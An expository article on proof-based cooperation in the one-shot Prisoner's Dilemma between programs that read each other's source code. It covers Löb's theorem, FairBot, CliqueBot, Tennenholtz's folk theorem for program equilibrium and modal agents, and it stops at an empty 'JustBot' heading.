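# Proof-based cooperation between agents with different code and different formal theories

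## Background: programs that read each other, and theories that talk about proofs

Proof-based cooperation is a way for two computer programs to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each program reads the other's source code, searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The idea draws on game theory from the 1980s about players who can inspect each other's decision procedures, and on a theorem in mathematical logic about provability that Martin Löb published in 1955. The standard result concerns a program that meets an exact copy of itself, but much of the interest is in programs that were written by different people, reason from different axioms, or differ in how long a proof they can search for.

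### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the table below gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gains a point by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. So two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Only the order of the four numbers matters. The game is played only once, so the usual explanation of how selfish players come to cooperate, that they can reward or punish each other in later rounds, does not apply.

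Now change what the players choose. Instead of picking a move, each player writes a program and submits it. Each program receives the other's source code as input and must output C or D, and the table then fixes the payoffs. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 studied this game, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave its solution concept the name *program equilibrium*. Write p(q) for the move that program p makes when it reads the code of q, and u(a, b) for the payoff of playing a against b. A pair of programs (p, q) is a program equilibrium if, for every other program p′,

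u(p(q), q(p)) ≥ u(p′(q), q(p′)),

and the same holds with the players' roles exchanged. In words: neither player could have done better by submitting something else while the other's program stayed fixed. Note that p′ appears twice on the right. A player who switches programs also changes what the opponent's program reads, and may thereby change what it does. In the ordinary game a deviation has no such side effect.

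Two simple programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, are useful test cases. Both ignore their input; CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium with 1 point each, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome. A pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and collect 3. To support cooperation, a program has to make its cooperation depend on the opponent's code. CliqueBot does this crudely, by cooperating only with an exact copy of its own source.

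Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program X *unexploitable* if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. Suppose two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, so that each player gets 2. A player who switches to another program still faces an unexploitable opponent, so they cannot get 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and can get at most 2. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. Vladimir Slepnev uses this argument in a 2012 draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*. The argument does not require the two programs to resemble each other.

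### Theories and what they can prove

A program that searches for proofs needs a fixed standard for what counts as a proof. From here on, a *theory* means a set of axioms and rules of proof that lets a program check whether any given text is a proof. Two theories will come up often.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with axioms for induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, so it has infinitely many, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

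ZFC is the standard theory of sets, and it suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics. Its axioms do not mention numbers, but one can define 0 as the empty set and n + 1 as the set n ∪ {n}, and every sentence of arithmetic then translates into a sentence about sets. Under this translation, ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, PA is equivalent in strength to ZFC without the axiom of infinity (the axiom that an infinite set exists), so the extra strength comes from that axiom. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, because in ZFC one can form the set of all natural numbers and verify that PA's axioms hold in it. PA does not prove this, if it is consistent. ZFC also proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a combinatorial statement about colourings of finite sets that PA does not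 prove.

However, the difference in strength hardly matters for the simplest facts about programs. A *Σ1 sentence* states that some computation halts with a given result, such as "program p, on reading q, outputs C". PA and even far weaker theories prove every true Σ1 sentence, because one can run the computation to its end and turn the record of the run into a proof. But a theory may be unable to disprove a false Σ1 sentence, because a computation that never halts leaves no finite record of that fact.

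### How a theory speaks about proofs

Proofs and sentences are finite texts, so we can number them. Under such a numbering (a *Gödel numbering*), facts about proofs become facts about numbers, which the language of arithmetic can express. For any theory T, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers x and y exactly when x is the number of a proof in T of the sentence numbered y. The sentence □_T φ states that such an x exists for φ, meaning that T proves φ. It is a Σ1 sentence because it asserts that a search through all texts for a T-proof of φ eventually halts.

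It is easy to confuse □_T φ with T ⊢ φ. T ⊢ φ is a claim that *we* make about T, from outside, that a proof of φ exists. □_T φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which a theory may prove, refute or leave open. Most mistakes in the area come from confusing the two, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) both warn readers about this. The theory in the subscript can differ from the theory that proves the sentence. PA can prove sentences of the form □_ZFC φ, so an agent that reasons in PA can draw conclusions about an agent that reasons in ZFC.

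For PA, ZFC and other reasonable theories, □_T has these properties, the *derivability conditions*:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □_T φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □_T(φ → ψ) → (□_T φ → □_T ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □_T φ → □_T □_T φ.

D1 is an instance of the point about true Σ1 sentences. If a proof of φ exists, then T can prove that it exists by exhibiting the proof and checking it. Under D2, T proves that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ. Under D3, T itself proves D1.

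### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

A program that checks whether its opponent cooperates with it needs access to its own source code. It cannot simply contain that code in quotation marks, since the quoted text would have to include a copy of itself, and so on. The standard solution is to write a template with a gap in it, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the complete text of the program. Programmers call this *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for anything that can be computed from a program's source code, one can write a program that computes it from its own.

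Arithmetic has a counterpart, the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence λ such that T proves λ ↔ C(⌜λ⌝), where ⌜λ⌝ is the Gödel number of λ. Loosely, λ states that it has property C.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence φ that states its own provability, so that T ⊢ φ ↔ □_T φ, is provable in T. Gödel had already shown that sentences stating their own *un*provability are true and unprovable. It seems that Henkin's sentence could be either provable and true or unprovable and false.

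### Löb's theorem

Löb answered Henkin's question with a more general result.

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The hypothesis is that T proves, for one particular φ, that if φ is provable then φ holds. T proves this only for those φ that it proves anyway, although one might expect a good theory to prove it for every φ. Every Henkin sentence is therefore provable in T and, if T is a theory like PA, true.

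The proof below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic*, with □ standing for □_T. Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ with T ⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → φ).
2. T ⊢ □λ → □(□λ → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □λ → □□λ, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □λ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ □λ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
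7. T ⊢ λ, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. T ⊢ □λ, from line 7 by D1.
9. T ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Only line 6 uses the assumption. The other lines use the diagonal lemma, the derivability conditions and propositional logic, so the theorem applies to any theory for which those hold, whatever else the theory proves.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be the false sentence 0 = 1. The sentence □_T ⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□_T ⊥, written Con(T), which expresses that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

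### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

An agent that acts on proofs is only as reliable as the theory behind them, and theories can meet different standards of reliability. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, *Σ1-sound* if it proves no false Σ1 sentence, and *sound* if all its arithmetical theorems are true. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false Σ1 ones. Neither converse holds.

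PA itself is sound. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and its rules lead from truths only to truths.

Let U be PA + ¬Con(PA), the theory that adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then U is consistent but not Σ1-sound. U is consistent because a contradiction in U would mean that PA proves Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. U is not Σ1-sound because its extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, namely that a search through the proofs of PA will eventually find a proof of 0 = 1. Since U contains all of PA's axioms, it also proves □_U ⊥, and therefore □_U φ for every φ. But U is consistent, so it does not prove every φ. The converse of D1 therefore fails for U, since U proves □_U φ for some φ that it does not prove. The converse does hold for a Σ1-sound theory T, because □_T φ is a Σ1 sentence and so must be true if T proves it.

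A theory can be Σ1-sound without being sound. One example is PA plus the axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound", which arithmetic can express in a single sentence. The axiom is false, so the theory is not sound. To see that it is Σ1-sound, suppose it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ. Then PA + ¬σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. It could then prove its own consistency, because if PA + ¬σ were inconsistent, PA would prove σ, and σ would be true by Σ1-soundness, contradicting the axiom ¬σ. But the axioms of PA + ¬σ are all true, so it is consistent and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, cannot prove its own consistency. Hence no such σ exists, and the theory is Σ1-sound.

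Σ1-soundness is the natural standard for theories used by programs that act on proofs of each other's cooperation, because "this program outputs C" is a Σ1 statement. A Σ1-sound theory may prove many false arithmetical statements that are more complex than Σ1, but if it proves that a program cooperates, the program does cooperate.

The tower of theories PA+n gives a scale of strength above PA. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. All of these theories are sound, each is strictly stronger than the one before (by Gödel's theorem), and ZFC proves the axioms of every one. PA + ¬Con(PA) contradicts PA+1.

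The tower matters because PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. DefectBot always defects, and PA proves this, but PA does not prove that *there is no proof in PA* of DefectBot cooperating. A theory is consistent if there is at least one sentence it does not prove, so a PA-proof of any sentence of the form ¬□_PA φ would yield a PA-proof of Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction essential, and it affects any agent that needs to know that another agent's proof search will fail.

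### FairBot meets its copy

For a theory T, FairBot_T is the program that cooperates with an opponent X if and only if T proves that X cooperates with FairBot_T. It obtains its own code by quining. As a formula:

[FairBot_T(X) = C] ↔ □_T [X(FairBot_T) = C].

A program that searches through infinitely many proofs never defects when there is nothing to find, because its search never ends. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat agents as arithmetical formulas. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of the opponent and defects if it is false. A program that can actually be run searches only up to a maximum proof length, its *budget*, and defects if it has found nothing.

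If T is Σ1-sound, FairBot_T is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when T proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and any such statement that T proves is true. Its behavior against itself is less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, which seems to create an infinite regress and make mutual defection the likely outcome.

The guess is wrong. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot_T(FairBot_T) = C". Substituting FairBot_T for X in the formula above gives T ⊢ φ ↔ □_T φ, so φ is one of Henkin's sentences. T proves □_T φ → φ from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem T proves φ. Since a proof exists, the search finds it, and both copies cooperate. This last step does not depend on T being sound, or even consistent, because FairBot_T responds only to the existence of a proof, which Löb's theorem guarantees.

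Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seemed coherent, but two copies of FairBot cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. The same argument from Löb's theorem gives mutual defection when the two moves are exchanged. Suppose a program *defects* if T proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program each find a proof that the other defects, so both defect.

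Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev, who had posed it as a puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He called his solution tentative. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify that a FairBot with a large enough budget cooperates with itself.

Slepnev's post also contained a harder puzzle, in which the other program is different, "possibly with a different proof system and different length limit". He imagined an AI built by humans facing one built by extraterrestrials. The short proof above does not cover that case, because it relies on the two programs being identical. When they are, a single sentence φ is both what the program tries to prove and a description of what it does. Two different programs require two sentences, one about each program's move. If the programs also reason in different theories,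 there are two provability predicates, and T₂ may not be able to use what T₁ proves about it.

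## Cooperation based on identical source code

Programs can cooperate without proving anything. CliqueBot only has to compare two texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent = the source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Several people found this program independently. McAfee described it in 1984 in an unpublished paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard published the same idea in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and built a general theorem on it. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld also credits a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein. Barasz and colleagues later named the program CliqueBot.

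### Howard's tournament

Howard wanted to make sense of an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in the same situation will reason in the same way, just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer. Both players will therefore make the same decision, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both should cooperate. It is hard to say whether this works for people, since it is unclear what it would take for two people to reason "in the same way". For programs, having the same code is clearly sufficient.

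Howard imagined a tournament in which every player meets every other player once. Players cannot recognise individuals, but they can read the opponent's program. Suppose five players are DefectBots and five are CliqueBots (which Howard called MIRROR). Each DefectBot gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 2 points against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

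CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's. Howard showed how to provide one with a short BASIC program that uses the quining trick to check a text instead of producing one. The program has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of stored data that repeat those instructions word for word, and an END line. It reads the opponent's program line by line, checking first that the opening lines match the stored data, then that the next lines match the same data with the word DATA in front. If everything matches, it prints "Same Program".

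Howard argued that the two programs need not be identical throughout, in reply to the objection that two players running the same program are really one player, who faces no dilemma. A more sophisticated program could look for the subroutine that its opponent uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and compare only that with its own. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in everything else, including their memories of earlier games. He also pointed out that one can write two programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

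### The equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So the pair is a strict program equilibrium, because any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least a point. The equilibrium between two FairBots is not strict, because a player facing FairBot can switch to CooperateBot and still get 2. Strictness also underlies Howard's remark that a small group of invading programs could not exploit a population of CliqueBots and would die out.

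Tennenholtz made the comparison part of the programming language, so his version does not need quining. A program in his language can refer to "the program of player 1" and "the program of player 2" and test whether the two files are equal. The language has no loops, so every program halts. He showed that the same test supports far more than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theorem needs two definitions. A payoff vector is *feasible* if the players can get it, on average, by each choosing a strategy, possibly a randomised one. Player i's *threat point* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when i responds as well as possible:

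v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's strategies of u_i).

A payoff vector is *individually rational* if every player i gets at least v_i.

**Folk theorem for program equilibrium.** The payoffs that players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

To reach a given vector of this kind, all players submit the same program. It lists the strategy each player should follow and, for each player i, the strategies the others should use to punish i. When the program runs for player j, it compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays the strategy listed for j. If player i's program differs, it plays j's part in punishing i. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most the threat point, which is no better than their payoff in the given vector. The converse, that no equilibrium gives a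 player less than the threat point, is easy to prove for two players. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least the threat point whatever the other does, and can submit a program that plays it unconditionally.

Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for similar results about repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the programs read each other before they move, so they punish a deviation in the same round.

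In the Prisoner's Dilemma both threat points are 1, so the theorem allows many equilibria. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 podcast interview by Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4. This is a bad deal for the first player, but it is better than the 1 point they would get by submitting anything else, so it is an equilibrium. The theorem does not help the players choose among the many equilibria, and the construction works only if they have all settled on the same plan and the same text.

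### What a text comparison has going for it

Comparing source code takes very little computation. CliqueBot can stop at the first character that differs, and it never has to read much past the length of its own code. It does not run the opponent's program, so it halts even if the opponent would loop forever.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable. If it cooperates with Y, then Y is CliqueBot and is reading CliqueBot's code, so Y cooperates too. This argument does not require any theory to be sound or even consistent, whereas FairBot_T's safety depends on T being Σ1-sound, which T itself cannot prove.

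Even cruder tests may be useful when computation is limited. Filan took part in a tournament on the forecasting site Manifold that limited the length of entrants' JavaScript programs and disqualified any that ran for too long. Many entrants had their programs search the opponent's code for a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan concedes that this does not quite make sense on close inspection, but his impression was that simple text checks were "better than nothing" for people who could not write a smarter program. Oesterheld is more skeptical, recalling an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which many programs also looked for particular words and, he thinks, the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

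Only tests that check *part* of the text fail this way. Howard discusses the same weakness in biology, where a gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them help anyone who has the label. A mutant with the beard but not the helpfulness then does better than both the helpful carriers and those without the beard. CliqueBot's label is its whole program, so nobody can copy the label without also copying the behaviour.

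The requirement that programs have identical text is sometimes easy to meet. Players who can talk beforehand can agree to use the same source code, and Oesterheld notes that it would not be unusual for two copies of the same AI model to play each other.

### How little it takes to break it

Cooperation based on identical source code can fail when two people write their programs separately. Howard noted that inserting extra spaces in one line of his program, and changing the stored data to match, produces a new type that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". An added comment would also prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew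 Critch, points out that if one program is in C++ and the other in Python, they defect against each other. Agents written as arithmetical formulas have the same problem, since two CliqueBots that use different Gödel numberings will not match.

Howard and McAfee independently reached the same solution, but their programs would have defected against each other because their code differed. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified a formula in the language of recursion theory.

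In Howard's tournament, ten identical CliqueBots would get 18 points each. If five of them had the same extra space in their code, all ten would get 13, because CliqueBots cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. If all ten differed slightly, each would get 9, the same as ten DefectBots.

A careless edit can have a worse result. Suppose someone adds spaces to an instruction in Howard's program but forgets to change the stored data. The edited program still compares its opponents with the old text, so it cooperates with the original program. The original detects a mismatch and defects, which leaves the edited program with a payoff of 0. The edited program also fails to recognise copies of itself.

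The equilibrium result still holds, but it does not explain how two players who have not communicated would both arrive at the same text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, calls equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile". Oesterheld says in the interview that this sort of robustness is still an intuitive notion, which papers in the area usually do not formalise.

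### Lists of approved programs

An obvious fix is to give the program a list of source texts to cooperate with. McAfee's and Howard's programs could have cooperated if each had listed the other. Barasz and colleagues call this approach brittle and opaque, because all the reasoning about whom to trust happens outside the program. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the creators of any two cooperating programs still have to anticipate each other explicitly.

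Lists are also difficult to use in practice. A listed program must cooperate with the version of the owner's program that contains the list, and adding an entry changes that program's text. So each time someone updates their list, their program no longer matches its entry on anyone else's list. Two programs that list each other also cannot quote each other in full, since each quotation would contain the other. Howard's P and Q avoid this through self-reference, but somebody has to design the two together. Safety also depends on the author having checked every entry, because a single listed program that defects makes the list's owner exploitable.

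A program could use a general rule instead of the list. Mikio Nakayama's *Kinship Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* defines players that cooperate with their "kin". Two programs are kin if they share a common ancestor and a program can compute whether they do. Nakayama shows that such players exist, and that for each of them there is also an altruistic player that sacrifices itself to the first player's kin.

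### Comparing normalised code

Another option is to clean up both texts before comparing them. Let N be a procedure that strips comments, standardises spacing and renames variables in a fixed order. The modified CliqueBot cooperates if N(opponent) equals N(its own code). If N never gives the same result for two programs that behave differently, the modified CliqueBot is still unexploitable, because an opponent that passes the test behaves as it would in the opponent's place, and therefore cooperates. The test is still quick and always ends.

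This deals with the extra space and the added comment, but N is part of the program too. If one author's N renames variables and the other's does not, the two programs contain different code, and normalising will not make them match. The authors can now write different text, provided they agree on a normaliser, and on a programming language unless N can translate between languages.

A program could also cooperate whenever its opponent behaves the same way it does, even if their code differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) consider such a program in *Program equilibrium* and point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same. To see why, take any program p that always halts and any computation M. Let q be a program that runs M for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's code. If M halts within that many steps, q plays the opposite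 of what p would play, and otherwise it plays the same as p. Since opponents can be arbitrarily long, q behaves like p against every opponent exactly when M never halts. A test for equal behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This holds even if only programs that always halt are allowed, because q always halts too.

Even a perfect test of whether two programs behave the same would not make CliqueBots with different source code cooperate with each other. Filan notes that "me" refers to a different text in "if equal to me, cooperate" than in "if unequal to me, defect", although the two look like ways of writing the same program. They cooperate with different opponents, so their behaviour differs.

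An agent could instead use a language model to predict whether its opponent will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after they replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings. CliqueBot, by contrast, would defect against a copy of itself if the names were changed. However, an agent that relies on such predictions will sometimes cooperate with a defector, so it loses CliqueBot's guarantee against doing so. This task was also easier than predicting how agents that read each other's code will act, because the opponent was fixed and did not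 read any code.

A player only needs to know what the opponent will do against it, though, not how the opponent behaves on all inputs. Van der Hoek and colleagues apply this idea to a restricted language of decision trees, in which a strategy can state conditions on the other player's moves. They call an outcome coherent if every move in it satisfies the conditions in the strategy that made it. The strategies no longer have to be identical, but there may be several coherent outcomes or none. If each player cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If one player's strategy is to match the other's move and the other's is to do the opposite, no outcome is coherent. Barasz and colleagues object that the approach therefore does not provide an algorithm that a player could run.

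## Cooperation based on what can be proved about the opponent's behaviour

FairBot acts on proofs, so it avoids having several coherent outcomes, or none. When two FairBots meet, the only possible outcome is mutual cooperation, even if their programs share no text. Throughout, both programs are assumed to reason in PA, and □ stands for □_PA.

### Two FairBots with different code

The two programs in the short proof are the same, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". They also give a longer proof for two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C" and B the sentence "FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C". FairBot₁ searches for a proof of B, and FairBot₂ searches for a proof of A.

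1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A).
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Line 1 comes from the source code. If PA proves A, then FairBot₂'s search finds the proof and FairBot₂ returns C, which is what B states. The same goes for FairBot₁ with A and B exchanged. Line 2 follows from line 1 by propositional logic. Line 3 holds because adding a step to a proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of A, and likewise for B (formally, this uses D1 and D2). Line 4 combines lines 2 and 3, and line 5 is Löb's theorem applied to the single sentence A ∧ B. PA therefore proves both A and B, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

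Only line 1 of the proof depends on the two programs' code, and it uses only half of each program's definition: that the program cooperates *if* there is a proof. The proof does not compare the programs or assume that they make the same move. The other half of the definition, that the program cooperates *only if* there is a proof, makes FairBot unexploitable but has no role in making it cooperate.

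So the argument also covers programs that are not FairBots. One such program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does, and also cooperates with any opponent whose code is shorter than 1,000 characters. A short DefectBot can exploit this program, but the program still satisfies its half of line 1, so it and FairBot cooperate with each other. CliqueBot does not satisfy line 1, because it defects against FairBot whatever PA proves.

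### A FairBot in Python and a FairBot in C++

Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. The languages matter only for line 1. PA's sentences are about numbers, so a FairBot must translate "my opponent returns C when it reads my code" into arithmetic before it can search for a proof. LaVictoire and colleagues note that any program can be represented as a formula of arithmetic, but the translation depends on the rules of the language the program is written in.

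Let p be the text of a FairBot in Python and q the text of a FairBot in C++. The Python program contains an arithmetical definition of how C++ programs run, and the C++ program contains one for Python. They search for proofs of these sentences:

- p searches for a proof of B: "the C++ program q outputs C on reading p".
- q searches for a proof of A: "the Python program p outputs C on reading q".

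PA has to prove one fact about each of the two fixed programs. For the C++ program q, it is □A → B, which holds because if a PA-proof of A exists, q's loop eventually reaches it, q's proof checker accepts it, and q returns C. For the Python program, it is □B → A, which holds for the same reasons. Lines 2 to 5 then remain valid without changes.

Most of the proof concerns the programs' proof checkers. One program might store proofs as strings and the other as trees, or they might use different Gödel numberings. PA must prove that each checker accepts every PA-proof once it is translated into that checker's format. PA does not need to prove that the programs resemble each other, or anything about how Python and C++ are related.

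The arithmetical definitions also have to be right. The C++ standard does not define what happens when a signed integer grows too large for its type. If the Python FairBot uses a definition that treats C++ integers as unlimited, it may find a proof that q cooperates when the real q does something else. With a more careful definition, it would prove nothing about a program that might overflow, so it would defect. A programmer who wants others to cooperate with their program therefore has a reason to write code whose behaviour is easy to prove.

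### Modal agents

FairBot's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's moves. Barasz and colleagues use a logic called GL (for Gödel and Löb) to define a class of such agents, which they call *modal agents*. GL's formulas are built from variables, ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), connectives such as "and" and "not", and □. Its axioms include D2 and a version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the variables with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as "PA proves".

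A formula is *fully modalized* if every variable in it is inside a □. An agent X is a modal agent if there are a fully modalized formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

"Simpler" means that each agent has a rank, and X may refer only to agents of lower rank, so the chain of references must end. An agent of rank 0 depends only on what its opponent does against it. If q stands for "the opponent cooperates with me", FairBot's formula is □q, CooperateBot's is ⊤ and DefectBot's is ⊥. PrudentBot also checks what its opponent does against DefectBot, so it has rank 1. The rule "do whatever my opponent does" has the formula q, with no □ around it, so it does not define a modal agent.

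**Theorem.** If X and Y are modal agents, their formulas (and those of the simpler agents they refer to) determine a formula ψ without variables such that PA ⊢ [X(Y) = C] ↔ ψ.

Suppose two FairBots meet. Let p stand for "FairBot₁ cooperates" and q for "FairBot₂ cooperates". Their definitions give p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, and therefore p ↔ □□p. By the fixed point theorem for GL, every equation in which p appears only inside boxes on the right has a solution that does not contain p, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. Here the solution is ⊤, so the FairBots cooperate. Mutual defection would require ⊥ ↔ □□⊥, which PA does not prove, because that would amount to proving that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Without the boxes, the equation would be p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false.

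The boxes also give a coherent outcome when a player that matches its opponent's move faces one that does the opposite, a case that has no coherent outcome without them. In the version with proofs, FairBot plays against OppositeBot, an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it.

 With p for FairBot's cooperation and q for OppositeBot's, p ↔ □q and q ↔ □¬p.

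One can solve such equations level by level. At level 0, every statement of the form □φ counts as true. At each later level, □φ counts as true if φ was true at every lower level. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the agents' actual moves.

| Level | FairBot (□q) | OppositeBot (□¬p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | D | D |
| 3 and above | D | D |

FairBot and OppositeBot defect against each other. OppositeBot is designed to cooperate with an agent if PA proves that the agent defects. FairBot does defect against OppositeBot, but PA does not prove this, because FairBot defects on the grounds that PA has no proof that OppositeBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA.

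Computing a match this way requires no proof search, and LaVictoire and colleagues mention a Haskell program that does it efficiently. Running the actual agents is much harder. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an introduction to the subject, assumes they have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any computation ever stops.

By the theorem, two modal agents with the same formula and the same list of simpler agents make the same moves against every modal agent, even if their variable names, comments or programming languages differ. PA must prove that each program follows its formula, as it does in the example with Python and C++.

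Some of this mathematics has been formalised so that a computer can check it. Duclaux and colleagues describe ModalAgents, a 2026 library by A. M. Berns that formalises modal agents in Lean. The library deals with unbounded provability, so it does not represent proof length, and it has no evaluator for running programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* instead formalises agents with bounded searches. It covers nine programs and all 45 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. People wrote the original proofs of the outcomes, and an automated pipeline then reproved 40 of the 45.

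### Opponents that provably behave alike

A modal agent may also meet programs that are not modal agents. Barasz and colleagues call two agents Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every agent W,

PA ⊢ [Y(W) = C] ↔ [Z(W) = C].

**Theorem.** A modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents.

To see why, let X be a modal agent. Its formula refers to Y only through sentences about Y's moves, such as "Y(X) = C". Replacing Y with Z turns each of these sentences into one that PA proves equivalent to it. If PA proves φ ↔ ψ, then by D1 and D2 it also proves □φ ↔ □ψ, so the replacement does not change X's move.

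Two opponents that always make the same moves are not necessarily behaviourally equivalent, and a modal agent may treat them differently. Consider an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA is consistent, so this agent defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. But PA cannot prove that the two always make the same move, because it would then prove its own consistency, so they are not behaviourally equivalent. A modal agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot will cooperate with DefectBot and defect against the other agent.

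The theorem implies that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. The edited version of Howard's program has extra spaces in an instruction but still compares its opponents with the original text, so it makes the same move as the original against every opponent, and PA can prove this from their code. Yet the original CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the edited version.

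### JustBot

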